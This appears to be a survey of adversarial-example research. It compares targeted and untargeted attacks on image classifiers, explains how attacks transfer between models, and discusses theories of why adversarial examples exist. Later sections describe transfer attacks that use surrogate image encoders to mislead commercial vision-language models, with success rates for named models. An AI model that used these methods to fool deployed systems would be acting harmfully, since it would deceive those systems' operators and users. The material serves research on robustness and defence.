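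On CIFAR-10, one step aimed at a chosen class succeeded in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks, while airplanes were hardest, at 24.7%. Of the noise images that fooled the network without a target, it classified 49.7% as frogs and none as trucks, airplanes, automobiles, horses or ships. The labels from an untargeted test are therefore a poor guide to which labels an attacker could obtain, since trucks never appeared by chance but were among the easiest classes to reach on purpose.

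Goodfellow and colleagues expected the method to do worse with more classes, because a step that raises one class's score may also raise another's.

### Four goals and the saliency-map attack

Papernot and colleagues separated the goals explicitly in 2015. They listed four:

1. Confidence reduction makes the model less sure of its answer.
2. Misclassification changes the label to any other class.
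3. Targeted misclassification produces some input, possibly a meaningless pattern, that the model assigns to a chosen class.
4. Source/target misclassification takes a particular existing input and makes the model assign it to a chosen class.

They put the ostrich pictures of Szegedy and colleagues under source/target misclassification and fooling images under targeted misclassification.

Their own attack pursues the fourth goal while changing as few pixels as possible. For each pixel it computes two slopes. One, a, is the rate at which the target's score rises as the pixel gets brighter, and the other, b, is the combined rate for all the other classes. These give the pixel a value on a "saliency map":

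S = 0 if a < 0 or b > 0, and otherwise S = a · |b|

A high value marks a pixel that raises the target class's output, lowers the other classes' outputs, or does both. The attack requires a positive slope for the target's output (a) and a negative sum of slopes for the other outputs (b). Too few single pixels met both conditions, so the attack looks at pairs. Suppose one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails one condition, but their sums are a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, so the pair qualifies. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the model outputs the target or 14.5% of the pixels have changed, which is 112 pixels on MNIST.

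Papernot and colleagues computed the slopes from the values just before the softmax, because the softmax makes the slopes extreme. Using the softmax's output probabilities would also make the second condition redundant. They add up to 1, so raising the target's probability lowers the others' total by the same amount.

The main experiment used 30,000 digits, each with all nine wrong labels as targets. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average when it succeeded. In a smaller test that darkened pixels instead, the attack succeeded in 64.7% of attempts. In online trials, people correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more than that changed.

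The difficulty of an attack depended on both the target digit and the starting digit. The digits 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy, perhaps because an attack that only adds bright strokes can hardly produce a thin digit. As starting digits, 1, 7 and 9 were easy to change and 0, 2 and 8 were hard. Papernot and colleagues tracked the probabilities during the attacks and found that difficult pairs of starting and target digits needed more changes to leave the original class. After that, reaching the target took a similar number of changes for every pair. Much of the difficulty of a targeted attack on MNIST was therefore the difficulty of causing any error.

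The saliency map has a weakness as a test of whether the target class has the highest score, because it adds up the score changes of all the other classes. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's score by 10 and the least likely class's score by 15. The attack rejects this pixel, even though the least likely class would not outscore the target. Checking pairs of pixels also becomes impractical for large images. For the ImageNet network they used, one step would require about 2³⁶ comparisons.

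### Sled dogs and the least likely class

On ImageNet, choosing a target can also make an experiment more informative. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, pointed out that an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They wanted larger mistakes, such as a dog classified as an airplane, so they targeted the class the network gave the lowest probability for the original image. For an accurate network, this class is usually very different from the correct one.

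They built the attack on an untargeted one, the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step with a small step size α. After each step it clips every value so that the image stays within ε of the original:

xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ + α sign(∇ loss(xₙ, y)) )

The least-likely-class method changes the label and the sign:

xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ − α sign(∇ loss(xₙ, t)) ), where t is the least likely class for x

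Each iteration changed every pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 brightness scale. With the limit ε set to 16, the attack ran for 20 iterations, enough to reach that limit and make some corrections.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, under several of these attacks. The network classified about 78% of the 50,000 unaltered images correctly.

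| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct class, many steps | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Towards the least likely class, one step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Towards the least likely class, many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The many-step attack with a target caused far more errors than the one without. The rule that a target is never easier to reach than the nearest error still holds, because it concerns the best possible perturbations, and these attacks only search for good ones. The table also counts every wrong answer, including images classified as neither their original class nor the least likely class, which was the target.

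The untargeted search must have missed some errors. Carlini and Wagner later attacked the same type of network and found an error for each of 1,000 correctly classified images, and the largest change to any pixel averaged about one brightness step. A plausible reason the untargeted search failed is that raising the loss for the correct class pushes an image towards a mixture of other classes that can change from step to step, whereas with a fixed target every step aims for the same class.

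Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, describe a related failure in SVMs with an RBF kernel. If the kernel is narrow, a step that lowers the current class's score can also lower the runner-up's score, so the runner-up never overtakes it. Their attack therefore follows the gradient of the current class's score divided by a specified rival's score. The rival is the target class if the attacker has one and the runner-up otherwise, so specifying a rival can help even an attacker who would accept any wrong class.

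### Easiest, random and hardest targets

The clearest comparison of the two goals comes from Carlini and Wagner, who ran the same targeted attack with targets of different difficulty. The L2 version of their attack solves

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · g(x + r), where g(x′) = max( max z_i − z_t , −κ )

Here z_t is the target's logit and max z_i is the current highest logit among the other classes. The bracket measures how far z_t is below max z_i. With κ = 0, this term falls to zero as soon as the two are equal. A positive κ makes the attack continue until z_t exceeds max z_i by κ.

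In the worked example with C as the target and κ = 0, the exact solution moves from (1, 1) at c = 1 to (0.5, 0.5) at c = 2 and (0, 0) at c = 3, and stays there for larger c. At first only x₁ changes, because A is the strongest rival. Once B is as strong a rival as A, both values must fall together.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of g. The best produced perturbations about a third as long as the worst, and the cross-entropy loss from earlier attacks did badly. They tried up to 20 values of c, with up to 10,000 steps each, and rounded the results to whole brightness levels so an image file could store them. They also wrote versions of the attack for L0 and the max norm.

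For each image, they targeted a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. The distance to the easiest class is the untargeted distance, as far as the search can find it. For ImageNet, they approximated the easiest and hardest cases by sampling 100 classes, and labelled those columns of the results "untargeted" and "least likely".

| Images and measure | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
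|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, max norm | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, max norm | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, max norm | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, pixels changed | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet, pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

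Every one of these searches succeeded, so an attacker with full knowledge of an undefended network could always make it output a chosen class. The extra distortion this required varied widely. In L2 distance, the hardest target was 1.9 times as far away as the easiest on MNIST, 3 times on CIFAR-10 and 7 times on ImageNet. The ImageNet ratio was over 100 when measured by the number of pixels changed.

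The number of classes can't be the only reason, since MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten. Part of the CIFAR-10 ratio comes from the network's accuracy of 80%. If the fifth of the images that it already misclassifies count as a distance of zero in the easiest case, the average for the rest is about 0.21, not 0.17, and the ratio falls to about 2.4.

The max-norm figures for ImageNet probably understate the gap between causing any error and causing a chosen one. A change of 0.004 is one brightness step, so rounding hides any error that a smaller change would cause. Carlini and Wagner's statement that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any desired label cannot hold for every image and target, because flipping that bit changes a pixel by only one step, and their averages for random and hardest targets are about 1.5 and 2.5 steps.

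The gap was much wider for the one-step attack. When Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM with a target and whatever ε worked best, it reached the easiest class on at least 99% of images in all three datasets. It reached a random class on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, and the hardest class almost never. Taking many small steps raised the ImageNet figures to 99% for random targets and 98% for the hardest. One step was enough to reach C in the worked example because that model is linear. In a network the gradient changes along the way, so the first gradient is more likely to become misleading when the target is distant.

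Carlini and Wagner's 100% success rate for FGSM on the easiest ImageNet class is not directly comparable to the 63% to 69% error rate that Kurakin and colleagues report in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Kurakin and colleagues took one untargeted step of a fixed size, whereas Carlini and Wagner picked the best ε for each image and, apparently, the best of the sampled targets.

DeepFool is another example of why comparing goals across attacks can mislead. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, its average L2 distance to any wrong class was 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Their own stronger attack reached a randomly chosen class at 1.76 and 0.33. It could find chosen errors at shorter distances than DeepFool found any error only because DeepFool's distances were well above the true minimum.

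### What "targeted" has meant

In older security papers, a "targeted" attack is aimed at particular samples or users, and an "indiscriminate" attack at any of them. Biggio and Roli keep these meanings and use a second pair of terms for the wrong label the attacker wants. An "error-generic" attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, and an "error-specific" attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular one.

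The two distinctions are independent. Someone who wants a face scanner to turn away one particular colleague has chosen the person but not the error, since it doesn't matter who the scanner mistakes the colleague for. Someone who wants it to accept any stranger as the director has chosen only the error. Biggio and Roli mention a paper that had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the two kinds of error, but they avoid that usage because it invites confusion.

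Most research on image networks now uses "targeted" for attacks that aim for a chosen class. Carlini and colleagues treat the term as another name for source-target misclassification, although Papernot and colleagues had used "targeted misclassification" only for attacks that need no particular starting image. Han and Rubinstein call an attack with a chosen class a "mimicry attack". Biggio and colleagues had used "mimicry" in their PDF experiments, which involved only two classes, to mean imitating known legitimate files.

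| What the attacker fixes | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the wrong label | untargeted, non-targeted, misclassification, error-generic |
| The wrong label, for an existing input | targeted, source/target misclassification, error-specific, mimicry |
| The label, for an input of any kind | targeted misclassification, fooling image |
| The samples or users under attack | targeted, in the older security sense |
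| Neither particular samples nor particular users | indiscriminate |

The 2025 taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST, the US standards institute, is meant to give researchers and security specialists a common language, but it still uses "evasion" in both senses. It defines evasion as altering a model's predictions "to the attacker's choices", which suggests a chosen class, but elsewhere it requires only that the model misclassify the input. It also uses "targeted poisoning", as the older papers do, to mean an attack on a few particular samples. Readers therefore have to check whether "targeted" means that the attacker chose the samples or the class the model outputs.

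### The smallest change or the most confident error

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as close as possible to the original. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change because they were studying how sensitive networks are. An attacker, Biggio and Roli argue, has a certain amount of room for changes and will use all of it to make the wrong answer as secure as possible. Their problem for any wrong class is

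maximise ( max z_i − z_y ), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

where max z_i is the highest score among the wrong classes. For a chosen class, the attacker maximises z_t minus the highest score among all the others. This is the quantity in Carlini and Wagner's attack with the opposite sign, so the two approaches differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Carlini and Wagner set the lead κ and look for the shortest perturbation, while Biggio and Roli set the distance and look for the largest lead.

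Suppose the attacker in the worked example wants the model to choose C and may move the input an L2 distance of up to 3. The minimum-distance attack stops at (0, 0), where C only ties. The maximum-confidence attack continues to about (−0.56, −0.56), where C leads both rivals by 1.12. If the real model differs slightly from the one the attacker studied, the second point is more likely to be classified as C.

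How far the attacker may move the input can determine which wrong class an untargeted attack produces. In the example, B is always the nearest error. But lowering x₁ lowers A's score and raises C's, so C gains on A by twice the change in x₁. If the attacker can move the input beyond an L2 distance of about 5.1, C can gain a larger lead over A than B can, and an untargeted attack that maximizes confidence would produce C instead of B.

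Biggio and Roli also want researchers to report a curve of accuracy against the size of the change. Their example is the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that recognises 28 kinds of object, in which small changes make it classify a laundry detergent as a cup. One version of the system rejected inputs far from its training examples. The curves show that this helped against small changes but not larger ones, which a single number would have hidden, and that this version lost some accuracy on ordinary images.

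They are right about single numbers, but they also say that minimum-distance attacks support guarantees only for an average level of perturbation, which is true only if a paper publishes just the average. For a known model, an image has an error within ε exactly when its smallest distance is at most ε, so the full list of smallest distances gives the whole curve. If three images have smallest distances of 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3, but the list also shows that a limit of 1.5 allows one error and a limit of 3 allows two. Neither kind of attack gives a real guarantee, because each can miss errors.

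The two approaches should therefore agree on how many errors a fixed, fully known model makes, if the searches are good enough. A large lead helps when the attacker is unsure of the model, or when something may alter the input before it reaches the model. An attacker who needs a particular class has more reason to want a large lead, because a targeted attack fails if a small disturbance makes any other class win, while an untargeted attack fails only if the correct class wins again.

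## Transfer from one model to another, with and without a chosen class

An adversarial example transfers when it is made for one model but also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST in 2013. They split the training digits in half. They trained network A, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and network B, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, on the first half. They trained network C, which had the same design as A, on the second half. For each network, they altered the test digits just enough to make it misclassify all of them, then gave the altered digits to the other two networks. They repeated the test after enlarging every perturbation to an RMS distortion of 0.1.

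| Altered against | Tested on | Training data | Errors, smallest change | Errors, distortion 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | different | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | different | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | different | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | different | 8.2% | 50% |
| A | B | same | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same | 6.25% | 96% |
| Random noise of similar size | A, B and C | – | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

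Szegedy and colleagues wrote that "a relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples also fool networks trained on different data. For the smallest perturbations this is hard to defend. Network C got 2.1% of unaltered test digits wrong and 2.4% of digits with similar amounts of noise, so 5.9% is a real effect but a small one. Later in the paper they concede that the examples become considerably less effective on a disjoint training set. The phrase fits the longer perturbations much better. (The paper describes the lengthening as 40%, but going from about 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two thirds.)

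The jump from 5.9% to 43% arises partly because the search looks for the smallest change that causes an error in A. The resulting digit is so close to A's boundary that C, with a slightly different boundary, can still classify it correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues also exchanged altered training digits among the six MNIST models whose distortions they had measured. Error rates on the exchanged digits ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Digits altered against the linear model with the strongest weight decay transferred best overall, but they also had the largest distortion, 0.14. Not every error is evidence of transfer, because that linear model misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits and 21.1% of those altered against the network with 100 units per layer.

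### Agreement on the wrong digit

All these figures count any wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first. They altered digits with FGSM against a deep maxout network and passed the ones it misclassified to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. The softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the softmax classifier made more errors than the RBF network. Among the digits that each classifier misclassified, the softmax classifier gave the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

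Two models that each picked one of the nine wrong digits at random would agree 11% of the time. A fair baseline would be higher, since a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, but it is unlikely to reach 84.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained with the methods of the time all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of that data, because otherwise it would not generalise. A perturbation that follows those weights should then push every such network towards the same wrong class.

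They acknowledged that this does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that transfer. The RBF result is also awkward for their hypothesis. RBF networks were their example of a strongly non-linear model, yet this one agreed with maxout on more than half of the shared errors, and with softmax on 53.6%. They concluded that the RBF network must have a strong linear component too. That may be right, but if agreement with a non-linear model also supports the hypothesis, almost no result of this test could count against it. The models might instead agree because certain digits look alike, or because different models learn the same faint but predictive patterns.

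### Surrogates trained on a model's answers

An attacker who has no similar model can train one, as Biggio and colleagues did for PDF detectors. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks with an attack that also generates its own training inputs. The attacker synthesises inputs, trains a surrogate on the labels the target model returns for them, and uses the surrogate to create adversarial examples (summarised in Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*).

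The attack worked on machine-learning services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. Papernot and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred between neural networks and quite different methods, such as decision trees. As Liu and colleagues point out, though, the attackers supplied the services' training data, and only the model and the training process were hidden from them. The images, of handwritten digits and traffic signs, were also simple.

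### Targets that do not survive the move

Liu and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples also transfer between large networks, and whether the second network gives them the label the attacker chose. They used five ImageNet networks (three versions of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each photograph, they picked a target label very different in meaning from the correct one. They then made adversarial examples using one network, or four at once, and tested them on a network not used to make them.

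| Prepared on | Goal | RMS distortion, in brightness steps | Success on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Any wrong class | about 23 | 61% to 95% |
| One network | A chosen class | about 23 | 0% to 4% |
| Four networks | Any wrong class | about 17 | 94% to 100% |
| Four networks | A chosen class | about 30 | 11% to 46% |

All the targeted images received the chosen label on the network used to prepare them, but hardly any did on any other network, and larger distortions did not help. Even when Liu and colleagues counted an image as a success if the target was among the second network's five most likely labels, the best rate was 10%.

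The attack on four networks averaged their probabilities and searched for an image that made the average probability of the target label as high as possible. Its success rate on a fifth network depended on how similar that network was to the four. Each of the three ResNets, tested against images made with the other two among the four, gave the target label for 38% to 46% of the images. VGG-16 gave it for 24% and GoogLeNet for 11%.

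These perturbations are much larger than the ones that fool a fully known model. Liu and colleagues could fool a single network with a distortion below 2 brightness steps, but those images transferred poorly. Transfer rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distortion and the pair of models. The 2018 report *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* gives a range from a few percent to almost 100%.

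Liu and colleagues then tried the images on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model was unknown. Of the targeted images prepared on VGG-16, 57% received labels that had nothing to do with the photograph, but only 2% received labels close to the target. For images prepared on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. For a picture of rosehips with the target "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), the service returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Liu and colleagues had to judge by eye whether a label was close enough, because Clarifai's vocabulary differed from the one used for the targets.

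### Why the target gets lost

A made-up example shows why a chosen class is harder to carry over. Suppose a photograph's correct class has a logit of 10, a similar class has 6 and the attacker's target has 0. On the surrogate, the perturbation lowers the correct logit by 9 and raises the target's by 9. A second model starts with the same logits but responds less strongly:

| Share of the effect that carries over | Correct class | Similar class | Target | Label |
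|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 6 | 9 | Target |
| 60% | 4.6 | 6 | 5.4 | Similar class |
| 30% | 7.3 | 6 | 2.7 | Correct class |

The second model makes an error once more than 44% of the effect carries over, but it gives the target label only above 67%. Between those thresholds, the attack transfers without its target label. The drop in the correct class's score and the rise in the target's may also carry over unequally. If the drop occurs in both models but the rise occurs only in the surrogate, lengthening the perturbation will not produce the target label.

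The decision regions that Liu and colleagues plotted fit this account. They moved a photograph of an anemone fish through a plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. The region where each network gave the correct label had nearly the same outline in all five networks, so a change that moves the image out of this region in one network tends to do so in the others. The networks differed outside that region, and even the three ResNets gave different labels far from the photograph. No network used more than 21 of its 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region. An image in such a hole is misclassified despite being close to the original, but the error does not transfer because the other networks have no hole there.

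In a second plot, along the direction of a targeted attack on four networks, the regions with the target label lined up in all four. The fifth network also had a target region, much smaller but centred on about the same place. A search on a single network can end anywhere in that network's target region, but a search on four tends to end in the part they share, which is more likely to lie inside the fifth network's region as well. Both plots start from the same photograph, so they are more useful as an illustration of this mechanism than as evidence for it.

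Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost at right angles to one another. This counts against the shared-classifier hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues. But with so many input dimensions, even a small departure from a right angle matters. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with any given gradient. If two networks' gradients had a cosine of 0.05, a perturbation made for one would move the image about 19 times as far along the other's gradient as noise of equal length. Most of the perturbation would still be perpendicular to the other's gradient, which may be one reason why transfer needs such large distortions.

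### A description as the target

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and answer in free text, so they have no fixed list of classes to choose from. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) adapts the two goals to free-text answers. An untargeted attack succeeds if the description no longer reflects the main content of the original image. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a second image and tries to make the model describe that one instead.

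Most attacks on commercial models use surrogate image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers representing its content. The usual choice is CLIP, a family of public models trained to match pictures with captions. The attacker solves

maximise (1/M) Σᵢ sim( Eᵢ(x + r), Eᵢ(x_t) ), subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

where x_t is the target image, E₁ to E_M are the encoders and sim measures how similar two lists are. The attacker then submits x + r to a commercial model that took no part in the search.

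Early versions rarely worked. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined the failures and found that the perturbations looked like uniform noise. In about 20% of failed attempts, the model gave a vague answer, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Their method, M-Attack, crops a random part of the altered image at every step, enlarges it to full size and makes it resemble the target. It uses three CLIP encoders and limits the perturbation to 16/255. By their criterion, it succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5.

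One of their comparisons supports the idea that chosen targets fail to transfer because the search fits the surrogate too closely. Without cropping, the altered images came closest to the target as measured by the surrogates, but they transferred worst. With cropping, the perturbation has to work on many partial views of the image, so it depends less on features specific to one encoder. Using a single encoder instead of three also cut success by about 40%.

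Newer attacks succeed more often with the same surrogates. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare images in many of the encoders' late layers, not only the last. They also switch off random parts of the encoders during the search and penalise perturbations on which the encoders disagree. Against ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, their attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack. One of their source photographs shows an ostrich, and the models described the altered version as people riding an elephant. On six of the ten models, the average success rate was 60.0% with one surrogate, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four.

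Smaller perturbations still transfer much less often. Reducing the perturbation to 8/255 lowered the average of Nie and colleagues on those six models from 81.4% to 47.7%, and reducing it to 4/255 lowered M-Attack's success against GPT-4o from 95% to 26%. Even at 16/255, the changes are not always obvious. In a test reported in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people judged about 30% of the images altered by M-Attack to be perturbed.

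Letting the model reason for longer does not reliably stop these attacks. Nie and colleagues found that their attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the suspicious part of an image and flagged it as uncertain, but still gave an answer close to the target.

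These attacks take hundreds of steps per image. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) reduced that number in *Beyond Random Starts* by training a network on 50,400 pairs of images to propose a perturbation directly, then refining its proposal with an existing attack. On six open models, 50 steps from this starting point succeeded slightly more often than 300 steps from a random one (63.4% against 61.6%). It also raised the strongest attack's success rate on three leading commercial models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) by 4.4 percentage points.

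### What counts as a match

A targeted attack on a classifier succeeds only if the model outputs the chosen label, but a model that describes images can produce a description that partly matches the target, so researchers have to set a threshold for success. Usually, the attacked model describes both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted a score above 0.3 as success, and Nie and colleagues a score above 0.5.

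The choice has a large effect, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, show with an attack that queries the target model to find which parts of an image to alter. The attack is the same in every column here, and only the score required for success changes:

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
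| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for four models from 2025, including GPT-5 mini. At a threshold of 0.8, M-Attack averaged 11%.

Li and colleagues also used a stricter measure. They gave each target image several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many appeared in the model's description. Against GPT-4o, 82% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword, 54% matched more than half and 13% matched all of them. The headline rate of 95% therefore mostly measures how often the attack moves the description towards the target's general subject. An attacker who needs the model to make a particular statement about the image would succeed far less often.

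Chance resemblance alone does not explain success at the lenient threshold, because older attacks judged by the same procedure scored as little as 2% against GPT-4o. Human annotators also largely agreed with the automatic judge. Three of them reviewed 300 descriptions for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy and counted 77.7% as matching the target, compared with 79.3% for the judge at 0.3. But the annotators and the judge were both answering a broad question, whether the description fits the intended content, so their agreement does not show that the matches were precise. Some descriptions also mix the two images, as in an example from Nie and colleagues where Gemini 3.1 described a "surreal, composite image" of a duck over a toy-like structure.

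An untargeted attack has no target to compare the model's output with, so its success must be judged another way. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), a second vision-language model is given the original image and the descriptions, but not the altered image, and judges whether the description is still correct. Using questions with known answers avoids much of this difficulty. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about photographs, and their attack reduced average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. An attack can also cause errors but often fail to cause the chosen one, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiments. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) compares its own attack with an earlier one after defences such as image compression. The two caused errors at comparable rates, but the earlier attack produced the intended description much less often.

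Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even when the attack has the same name. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that M-Attack succeeded on 9% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues report 42.8% against what they call Claude 4.6, citing the documentation for Sonnet 4.6. Both papers allowed changes of up to 16/255 and 300 steps. Nie and colleagues used a stricter threshold for success, so the threshold cannot explain their higher rate. Chance cannot explain the gap either, because the 95% confidence interval for the 9% rate ends at about 16%. The papers may have differed in the judge, the preparation of the images or the exact version of the model. Comparisons between attacks within one paper are therefore more reliable than any single success rate.

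## Later explanations: theorems, retraining experiments and tests on people

When separately trained models make the same errors, the errors probably have a common cause. Szegedy and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to pockets in the input space, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the near-linearity of models, but these explanations account for the shared errors only in part. From 2018 on, some researchers proved that if the data meet certain conditions, most inputs must lie close to one that the model misclassifies. Others trained new networks only on adversarial images to find out what the perturbations contain, or tested whether the perturbations also affect people.

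### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem with a known answer for every input. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates, drawn at random from the surface of one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point came from, and the point's distance from the centre is enough to do this perfectly.

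The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack kept the length of each input fixed, so the correct label could not change.

The explanation is that almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator when there are many dimensions, wherever one draws the equator. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere. Its errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, though, a cap that holds 1% of the surface reaches almost down to the equator, so it is close to nearly everything else. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest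 error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

With n = 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit on this distance is 0.10. To double the limit, the error rate would have to fall below two in a million. With 50,000 dimensions and the same error rate, the limit would be 0.01. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the limit.

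The theorem turns an error rate into a distance, so it guarantees nothing about a classifier that makes no errors. It therefore does not make adversarial examples inevitable, even on the spheres. One of the three designs used squared units, which can represent an input's length exactly. It learned a perfect solution when given an unlimited supply of training points. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a way to build a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres that withstands small perturbations.

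Gilmer and colleagues also started training the network with squared units from a perfect solution. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose, and the attack found errors again after 1,000 steps. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021) base a general explanation on this kind of gap between average and worst-case performance. They propose that more training data can make errors rare much faster than it shrinks the largest error. They concede that this does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks of different designs.

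### Do natural images meet the conditions?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for inputs whose values lie between 0 and 1, as in images. They describe each class by a probability density. Let U be the highest density anywhere in the class, on a scale where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixel values. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of those combinations. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an error, with a probability of at least

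1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For an evenly spread class, ε = 1 is enough to cover 99.97% of the images, whatever their size.

Neighbouring pixels in natural images usually have similar values, so photographs of dogs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and U is enormous. Suppose a class takes up no more volume than a box in which each of n pixels varies over half of its range. U is then at least 2ⁿ, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 0.33√n, an RMS distortion of a third of the full brightness range. If each pixel varies over a tenth of its range, the distortion rises to 0.6 of the full range, more than it takes to turn any image a uniform grey. The theorem is correct, but on these assumptions it does not explain errors caused by changes that people can hardly see.

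Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A network trained on adversarial examples had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0. A theorem based on the error rate alone therefore cannot explain why the ordinary network's errors are so close to the digits.

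The guarantee is even weaker for the max norm. At the common limit of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for an evenly spread class, so there is no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not improve much on this. A classifier can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "don't know" for most of the space, although an attacker could then push images into that region.

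The theorem covers any rule that gives each image one label, including human judgment. If natural images met its conditions at barely visible distances, most photographs would have a near-identical copy that people label differently. People generally give such copies the same label, which is evidence that natural images don't meet the conditions at those distances.

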